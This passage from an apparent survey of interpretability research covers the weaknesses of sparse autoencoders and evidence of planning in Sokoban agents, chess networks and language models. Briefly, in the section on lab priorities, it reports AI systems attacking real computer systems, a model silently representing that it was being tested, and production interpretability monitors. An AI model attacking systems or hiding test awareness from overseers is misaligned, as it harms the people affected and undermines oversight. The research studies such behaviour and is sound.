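The penalty can distort the features. In a larger autoencoder, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* described a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, that split into three. Chanin and colleagues later described a worse problem, feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on particular examples because a more specific one fires instead.

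Training would favour this because it lowers the penalty on feature activations. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction a and the word "short" by a direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles. When the word is "short", an accurate autoencoder would activate both features at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. But it could learn a single feature in the direction (a + c)/√2 and activate it at strength √2, which reconstructs a + c equally well for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The "starts with S" feature would then not activate on "short", and someone relying on its label would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the first letter.

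Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on artificial data with known features, to see which features the designs missed. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and each data point combined about 20 of them. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data. In a more realistic test, some features were thousands of times rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. The features recovered were almost all common ones. This is a concern for safety work because a feature for some dangerous behaviour might be rare in ordinary text.

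A real model has no such answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues built baselines that could learn only in part. One kept its feature directions fixed at random values. Another fixed the encoder, which decides when each feature fires. A third let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. If the standard scores measure whether an autoencoder has learned real features, these versions should do much worse:

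| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated readability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is a little less damaging to autoencoders than it looks, because the third baseline could still learn a good deal. It required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between a direction and its starting point. A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even so, a score that is almost the same for this baseline and full training can't show that an autoencoder has found the right features.

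Another check is whether two autoencoders find the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that autoencoders with similar effects on a model can contain different features. More training data may not help much. In one of the paper's comparisons on the small model Pythia-160M, ten times as much data raised the share of the model's performance that survived reconstruction only from 0.972 to 0.977.

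Such shares can hide a serious drop in performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction at a single layer usually made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Large models improve so slowly with more computing power that a small increase in loss is equivalent to a large cut in computing power. Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on autoencoders for GPT-4, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed that the problem was real but guessed that the method could still be useful.

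### Plain probes did better on practical tasks

In 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind (Smith and colleagues) tested that guess by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features could fit the training examples but generalized distinctly worse to the new kinds of request. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

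Others got similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including under conditions that should have favoured autoencoders, such as scarce data and incorrect labels. Autoencoder features sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Wu and colleagues found that autoencoders weren't competitive for detecting concepts or for steering, and that prompting the model worked best for steering.

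In the board-game networks, too, probes beat autoencoders and the standard scores missed real improvements. Both weaknesses later appeared in language models. In this respect the findings from small networks transferred well, although the weaknesses got less attention than the method's successes.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers can train one only for something they already suspect. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are poor tools for acting on known ones. For example, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o without having to guess in advance that a villainous character was involved. This is a strong reply to anyone who calls the method useless, but it doesn't support the broader claim that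 autoencoders reveal all, or even most, of what a model represents.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested a simpler alternative to autoencoders for discovery, using a model's own neurons, which need no extra training. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steering behaviour with them worked about as well as using trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

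The sparse autoencoder has transferred in a changed form. It still finds some meaningful features that affect behaviour, but it misses many others, and researchers can't reliably use the usual scores to identify which features are real.

### Connections that are only noise

Even if an autoencoder found every feature correctly, researchers trying to explain the model would still have to work out how the features in one layer affect those in the next. Superposition interferes with that too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses Elhage and colleagues' toy network to show how.

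That network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the entries of WᵀW are the effective connections between input features and output features. In the earlier example, two features shared one dimension with weights of +1 and −1. Each feature's connection to itself is then 1, and its connection to the other is −1. The network's task is to copy its input, which requires only the connections of 1. The connections of −1 are interference weights, which exist only because the two features share a dimension. They make each feature appear to suppress the other.

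One way to identify interference weights is to remove each connection and measure the change in error. A connection counts as interference if removing it does not increase the error. If each feature is on 5% of the time, removing the first feature's connection to itself adds 0.0475 to the expected squared error, because the network misses that feature whenever it occurs alone. Removing the second feature's connection to the first reduces the error by 0.0025, because the second feature no longer cancels the first when both are on.

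Olah and colleagues then trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice, from different random seeds. The real connections were clearly positive in both versions, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared connections in two one-layer language models. But some real connections in those models were as small as the interference, so researchers couldn't simply discard every small connection. Reproducing this overlap required a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions.

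Testing every connection is impractical in a large model, since 10 million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried estimates that need less computation, such as a connection's average effect, and some looked promising in the toy network. They describe all of this work as preliminary and deserving low confidence, and the toy network resembles real models only in general appearance. But they suspect interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model at once. Anthropic's attribution graphs avoid much of the problem by tracing only what happened on one prompt.

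Switching from autoencoder features to neurons may not remove this obstacle. Neurons in different layers affect each other through the residual stream, so if the stream holds features in superposition, some of the apparent connections between neurons will also be noise.

### Models that also take images

Early evidence from multimodal models supports the idea that a neuron that seems to have several meanings can have a single abstract one. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. One of its neurons responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man, which look nothing alike but are obviously connected. Similarly, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had found it with an autoencoder trained only on text.

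Researchers have since trained autoencoders on vision-language models directly. Pach and colleagues (2025) reported that the resulting features in CLIP were considerably more likely than the original neurons to have a single meaning, according to a measure they checked against human judgements. Changing a feature in CLIP's image encoder also changed what LLaVA, a chat model that uses this encoder, wrote about a picture. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024) used a 72-billion-parameter model to label features in an 8-billion-parameter one, and some of those features could steer the smaller model's behaviour.

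The basic method therefore works on these models too. But a feature can steer a model without being one of the units the model uses, and neither study had a known correct answer to check its features against, as the chess work had with the board. Korznikov and colleagues ran their partly random baselines only on language models, so it is too early to assume that the scores mean more for images.

### Does varied training make features readable?

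In CoinRun, agents developed readable features only when they had trained on enough different levels. One could test this diversity hypothesis in foundation models by training several of the same size and design on text of varying diversity, then having people rate their features without knowing which model they came from. The recent studies of neurons instead examine finished models that differ in size, design and training data at once, so the hypothesis is untested at this scale. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) responds to the Goodfire results by emphasizing the role of data, but it is a commentary and includes no experiment.

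Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 suggests that diverse training data is not enough to make neurons readable. The share of readable neurons in the last layer went from almost none to nearly all with the same training images, so the architecture must have made the difference. The CoinRun team also found that a simpler architecture made its agent easier to read. Anyone testing the diversity hypothesis on language models would need to keep the architecture fixed.

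### Moving away from complete explanations

By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes its new approach of choosing practical safety problems and measuring progress on them directly.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but that a complete account of this kind has proven difficult. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can rely less on reading it. Another is that Claude and other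 systems have already misbehaved, in some cases by attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to know what the models were representing at the time.

Some newer tools translate activations into ordinary language instead of a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a description can be useful without being true in every detail, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs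 monitors based on such tools in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

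## Plans formed inside Sokoban and chess networks

The clearest evidence that a game-playing network can represent future moves and use them to choose the current one comes from Sokoban and chess. Labelling a network's features doesn't show whether it plans, because a CoinRun agent could have a readable feature for coins and still choose each jump from the current screen, without representing later moves.

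### An agent that played as if it planned

Programs that plan usually have a model that predicts the effect of each action and a search procedure that uses the model to compare sequences of actions. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built a Sokoban agent with neither. They trained it by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its network, called a DRC, is made of standard components. Each layer is convolutional and has a memory that lasts from one move to the next. The most reliable version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before every move. Each pass through the layers is called a tick.

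After a billion training steps, this agent solved 99% of unfamiliar levels. An agent designed to simulate the results of its moves solved 84% in the same tests.

Guez and colleagues judged whether an agent plans by its behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time to think. Their agent trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. When they made it stand still for up to ten moves at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. The board doesn't change while the agent stands still, so the gain must come from the extra computation. A simpler recurrent network didn't improve with the extra steps.

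Heuristics might produce the same behaviour as planning. Guez and colleagues accepted this possibility because they doubted that a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. Their position is reasonable for measuring ability, but someone who wants to read an agent's plan before it acts needs to know whether the network contains one.

### Three conditions for planning

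Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside a DRC agent with three layers and three ticks per move, trained for 250 million steps. They counted an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- It forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

A push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, so the researchers guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they probed for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, with "never" as a possible answer for both. These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so they can't be assigned until the episode is over. A probe that reads them from the current activations is therefore predicting the agent's behaviour.

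The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting that label. The team therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five possible labels and averaged them.

At every layer, probes on the activations did far better than probes on the raw board. Giving the probes the eight surrounding squares as well helped the raw-board probes considerably, since the direction of a push depends on what is nearby, but made little difference to the probes on the activations. The activations at the square itself evidently already contained the relevant information. This is strong evidence that the agent forms something like a plan.

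### Searching from both ends

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, most of the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over several ticks, both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several grew at the same time.

This resembles parallel bidirectional search, which can save a lot of work. If a route takes ten moves with three options at each, a search from one end might have to examine 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. Two searches that meet in the middle would examine 2 × 3⁵, or 486.

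The network also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned a short route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. When the researchers kept the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later behavior with steadily increasing accuracy.

These revisions suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but evaluation is the least well supported of the three conditions. The examples are qualitative, and simple rules that remove conflicting arrows could improve a plan without the network predicting its outcome.

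### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in others it had to push a box to a target. They made 25 levels of each kind and turned them into 200 by rotating and reflecting them.

The agent normally took the short route. To change this, the team added vectors from the probes to the activations:

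g′ = g + w

Here g is the list of activations at a square, and w is the vector of the probe's weights for one answer. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of similar size.

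| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can turn the agent away from it, but their results varied widely from one set to another. The probe vectors were much more consistent, and in the examples the team examined, the decoded plan also switched to the long route. This is good evidence that the plan influences the agent's actions, at least in simple levels built for the experiment.

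The agent's training history supports the same conclusion. The team tested the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million, and it began to benefit reliably from thinking steps only once the two concepts were well developed in its activations.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. Changing the planned direction of a box at one square had the intended effect 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously trapping the box. The corresponding figures for the agent's own planned direction were only 7% and 21%, so the plan for the boxes matters most.

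The researchers also explained why extra thinking time helps. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to delay moving boxes until its plan was ready.

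### The circuit that builds the plan

Probes show what a network represents, but not how the network computes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the computation in a DRC network through its weights. The network has 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, high values mark squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. A researcher can read the plan from these channels without training a probe.

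The team tested this by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this information from the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. Erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

As a simplified example of how the network builds a route, suppose a corridor has squares numbered from left to right, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. The box must move right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5.

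1. The layers that read the image activate the "right" channel at square 2, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target.
2. Convolutional weights copy activation from each square to its neighbours. One set extends the route forward from 2 to 3, and another extends it backward from 5 to 4. The two halves now meet.
3. Negative signals at the target and at obstacles stop the route from growing too far.

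If there is a wall on square 5 instead, a box can't be pushed right from square 4, so the channel becomes negative there. The weights that extend routes backward then carry the negative value to squares 3 and 2, which removes the useless route. Other weights let a route turn a corner. When two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, such as right and down, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. After the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

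The same mechanisms appeared in four other networks trained from different random seeds. After identifying the weights that extend routes, the researchers multiplied them by 1.4, which let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

On this account, the agent evaluates its plans only to a limited extent. The negative signals amount to predictions that certain pushes will fail, and the network drops routes that depend on them. But it doesn't seem to compare the rewards of two routes that would both work. Every step reduces the reward, so the shorter route is better, yet the activations don't record a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two halves meet sooner. In an experiment that exploited this, the agent was made to choose the longer of two routes.

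In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 study argues that the path channels behave somewhat like a value estimate, because they carry favorable and unfavorable information along a route. The two views are compatible. The network evaluates plans by rejecting those that fail, but there is little evidence that it compares those that succeed.

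### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, much larger than a typical small game agent or the Sokoban network, which has 1.3 million. It was trained to imitate the results of searches that used an earlier network, so its training encouraged looking ahead more directly than the Sokoban agent's did.

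The chess network Leela treats each of the 64 squares like a token in a text, so the researchers had an idea of where it might store a future move. It is much less obvious where a language model might store, for example, a rhyme it has planned. The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They counted each side's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

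If Leela looks ahead to the checkmate, information at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. To test this, the team made a small change to each position that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing one square's activations with those from the altered position. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding those involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, had an average effect of only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

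One attention head often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight that linked these two squares to zero had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights for that position to zero. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Blocking those heads from carrying information about what the piece could do after the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This suggests that the network takes some account of a future move's consequences. A probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time in the trained network, compared with 15% in an untrained one.

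Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary play. They also followed only one line of moves in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to later moves and alternative lines. The fifth move often had a clear effect, while the seventh seemed close to the network's limit. In puzzles with two about equally good lines, disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other, as one would expect if it considers both.

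A newer Leela network also seems to handle its candidate moves largely separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computation down into sparse features and listed the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average. But two moves usually involve different pieces and squares, which weakens this as evidence that the network compares future lines. When both moves began from the same square, the overlap was 13.7%.

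### Finding the right move and not playing it

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. About half of the missed checkmates took only two moves by the player.

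The look-ahead mechanism still seemed to work in these puzzles. A probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved, and disrupting the look-ahead reduced the probability of the correct move. But later layers increasingly favoured safe play, while the solutions usually required a sacrifice. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

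Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the look-ahead. However, part of the steering's effect may be to encourage aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward. In a general set of puzzles, the same steering also let the network solve 34.4% of those it hadn't solved at any layer.

In one example from Lin and colleagues, the newer network could have given checkmate in one move, but it assigned that move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a higher probability to a pawn capture. Removing one of the network's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability of the checkmating move to 91.7%. They traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

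When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, an average of 93.1% of the search effort went to the correct move, so the training signal did not cause the lost solutions. As in CoinRun, the signal was correct, but what the network learned from it failed in unusual conditions. Even an accurate reading of a plan may therefore not predict what a network will do.

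### Heuristics that only look like search

The main rival explanation is that these networks have learned many heuristics that together resemble search. This deserves to be taken seriously because Nikankin and colleagues, whom Sandmann and colleagues cite, found that networks can do arithmetic with a set of heuristics instead of a general method.

There is strong evidence against heuristics that simply connect the current position to a good move. They wouldn't explain why the destination of a later chess move matters so much to the current one, why marking a route "never" sends a Sokoban agent the other way, or why the agent's plan keeps improving while the board stays the same.

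Heuristics that operate on future moves are harder to rule out. The Sokoban network's weights contain rules such as "if a box goes right from this square, it will probably go right from the next one too". These rules are simple, but applying them repeatedly produces complete routes through levels the agent has never seen. This seems to count as search, though a limited kind. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the agent to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on anything larger, no matter how long it had to compute. It later succeeded with strengthened weights, which suggests that the signal fades along very long routes.

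The question is more open in chess, because nobody has traced Leela's look-ahead in comparable detail. Jenner and colleagues chose positions that a weaker network misjudged, which makes simple heuristics an unlikely explanation, but Leela may use more complicated patterns. Cruz found that different attention heads mattered depending on which squares the moves shared and whether checkmate was near, which fits a collection of specialized patterns. But the head that linked the third move to the first also responded to similar patterns involving the fifth and seventh moves, so at least part of the mechanism is general. Cruz concluded that the experiments couldn't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

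## Plans formed inside language models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, finishes a rhyming couplet. They found that the model represented possible rhyming words before it began the second line. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it could instead choose each word as it comes and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, which is what they had expected to find.

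### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace what had contributed to the last word. Several important features were active at the newline token that ends the first line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

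The candidates also affected earlier words in the line. The "rabbit" features contributed to "like", which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features at the newline, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Steering had an effect only at the newline. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "fall", for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which does not rhyme.

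This is strong evidence that Haiku can plan a line, but weaker evidence about how often it does. The team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the transcoder missed the features or the model was improvising. Their tracing method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

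Lindsey and colleagues' study appeared in March 2025, around the same time as Bush and colleagues' evidence of planning in Sokoban. It cites earlier work on games, but the experiment grew out of a method for tracing computation in language models rather than a prediction from a game agent. The two findings are therefore closer to parallel discoveries than to transfer. Researchers can still compare them to see whether small agents and language models plan in the same way.

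### Aiming for a word and leading up to it

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later, from backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. The rabbit experiment had shown both, since the "rabbit" features caused the model to write the final "rabbit" (forward planning) and the earlier "like" (backward planning).

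A model can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Suppose it represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas". That representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later, but it would have written "is" in between anyway. Both definitions also require a causal test, since a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead without any planning.

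A simple test of backward planning uses the English articles "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only if the model will then output "accountant". The two smallest models always produced "a". Only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

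Features for "accountant" were already active before the model wrote the article. When the researchers set such features to zero, the models became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had chosen the wrong article, it often switched to the right one. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they had the beginnings of the mechanism even though they often failed.

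Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the direction for "accountant" simply favours "an", with no planning involved, by amplifying the planning features while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker and hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must normally pass through other features, such as those for choosing an article. The larger models also chose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number they had yet to write. This makes it less likely that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, because "is 1" is a much less plausible unit.

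Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) found a similar effect in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions with a one-noun answer and steered the models' activations at the question mark. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often before they reached the noun. Their smallest models did better than Hanna and Ameisen's partly because the test was easier. A model could pass by shifting towards the right article when steered, even if it didn't reliably choose that article by itself.

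Planning one word ahead is therefore fairly well established. Evidence from code covers a greater distance but is harder to interpret. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examined 60 short programming problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve. One required sorting pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

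By their criteria, this counts as planning because the feature favours a future token, and suppressing it changes the words in between and removes that token. However, once the model has closed the bracket, the "1" no longer has a place. The feature might represent something more general, such as the need for a sorting rule. In other problems, and even at neighbouring tokens in the same problem, the model improvised.

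### Four tests on open models

The carrot couplet became the standard test for planning over a whole line. Nainani and colleagues gave it to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model apparently had not chosen the rhyme in advance.

Larger comparisons followed in 2026. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines on 43 topics, and Maar and colleagues used 1,050 lines with ten different rhymes. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) looked for the tokens where changing the activations would change the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested whether the newline result held in small models.

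| Study | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | 5 Qwen-3 models, 0.6–14 billion parameters | Change the rhyme features at the end of the first line | New rhyme in about 40% of couplets in the larger models, but little sign that the line led up to it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from four families, 1–32 billion | Steer the last word of the first line, or the newline | New rhyme about as often as most models rhymed normally, and the line led up to it |
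| Ma and Rui | 14 models from three families, 0.6–70 billion | Replace activations at the last word or the newline | Newline changed the rhyme in 67% of lines in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in the others |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6–2.6 billion | Steer the newline, or replace its activations in one model | After replacement, new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without it |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies addressed different questions about the line, where the model stores the rhyme, and the model size at which planning begins.

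### How much of the line prepares for the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models, as did Maar and colleagues, but only Maar and colleagues reported clear backward planning. The choice of models can't fully explain the different results, but the two teams used different tests.

Hanna and Ameisen steered a model towards a new rhyme and saved the line it wrote, along with the line it had written normally, both without the last word. Then, while still steering, they asked the model to finish each one. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have found that rhyme more easily there, but it was about equally successful with both lines.

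Maar and colleagues steered by adding the difference between two averages:

h′ = h + 1.5 (m₂ − m₁)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, m₁ is its average over lines with the original rhyme, and m₂ is its average over lines with the new one. The researchers also took second lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them without the first line or any further steering. The rest of the second line was then the only clue to the rhyme, but the model still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance for both kinds of line. Steering left the first line unchanged, so the first line's topic can't explain why the second line now suited a different rhyme.

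This second test is probably more sensitive. In Hanna and Ameisen's version, the steering already supplies the rhyme, and a capable model may be able to fit it to almost any line. A line with only slight preparation for its rhyme could pass one test and fail the other.

The preparation also seems to come late. In one of Maar and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that a house "stood for years, enduring every trick", to rhyme with "brick". When they steered it towards "pain", it wrote that the house endured "sun and rain". In Gemma2 9B, they traced much of the effect to two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line. Copying these heads' steered activations reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in four examples. The heads usually mattered only near the end of the second line.

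Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in a minority of couplets. Some features favoured a particular word, such as "night", early enough for the model to write "in the night". When they added such features while models were writing ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes produced the whole phrase. Both studies therefore support planning over a short phrase, but neither shows that these open models routinely build a whole line around its last word, as Haiku did in the carrot couplet.

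### Planning ahead or looking back

Even if researchers succeed in changing the rhyme, the model may not have planned it, because the word that determines the rhyme is already in the prompt. A model can write its line, attend back to "brick" and only then pick a word that rhymes with it. Making the activations at "brick" resemble those at "pain" changes the information it retrieves at that step.

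All of Maar and colleagues' models responded to steering at the last word, but a model that improvises would respond too. Hanna and Ameisen's evidence of forward planning in couplets is also compatible with improvising. They found that Qwen-3 models detect that the second line is nearly over, attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound they need. This meets the definition of forward planning because an earlier representation causes a later rhyme, but it doesn't show that the models had chosen a word in advance.

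The newline is a better place to look because it has no rhyme of its own. Ma and Rui used pairs of first lines that differed only in their last words, which were near-synonyms such as "fright" and "fear". They ran a model on both lines and copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run. If those activations carry the rhyme, the model's next line should rhyme with "fear".

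In Gemma-3-27B, copying the last word's activations changed the rhyme when done in the early layers, but stopped working at around layer 30. Copying the newline's activations began to work at about the same depth and produced the new rhyme 63% of the time at the best single layer. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the newline accounted for most of the newline's effect. Changing only the information they carried between those two positions produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines. In all the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, copying the newline's activations had almost no effect, while the last word continued to matter.

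Probes could also read the upcoming rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models. The Sokoban agent used the plan that probes decoded, but most of these language models apparently didn't use the decoded information, at least at that token. Someone relying on probes alone would have concluded that models in three families formed plans, instead of just one model.

Gemma-3-27B may not have chosen a word by the newline either. The information copied from "fright" could specify only the rhyming sound, leaving the choice between "night" and "light" still open. The evidence from Haiku is stronger because the researchers found and injected particular words.

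### Small models and imperfect tools

Jacopin's tests make it unlikely that small models store the rhyme at the newline. In one test, Jacopin steered the model at the newline towards a chosen word and had it write a whole line. With one set of features, Gemma 2 2B began its line with the injected word, "around", in 703 of 720 cases. But it then used the original rhyme, as in "Around the town, she went about".

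When Jacopin counted only lines that didn't contain the injected word, the number with new rhymes fell from 17 to zero. The full count rose from 21 to 38 only because it included lines that merely repeated that word.

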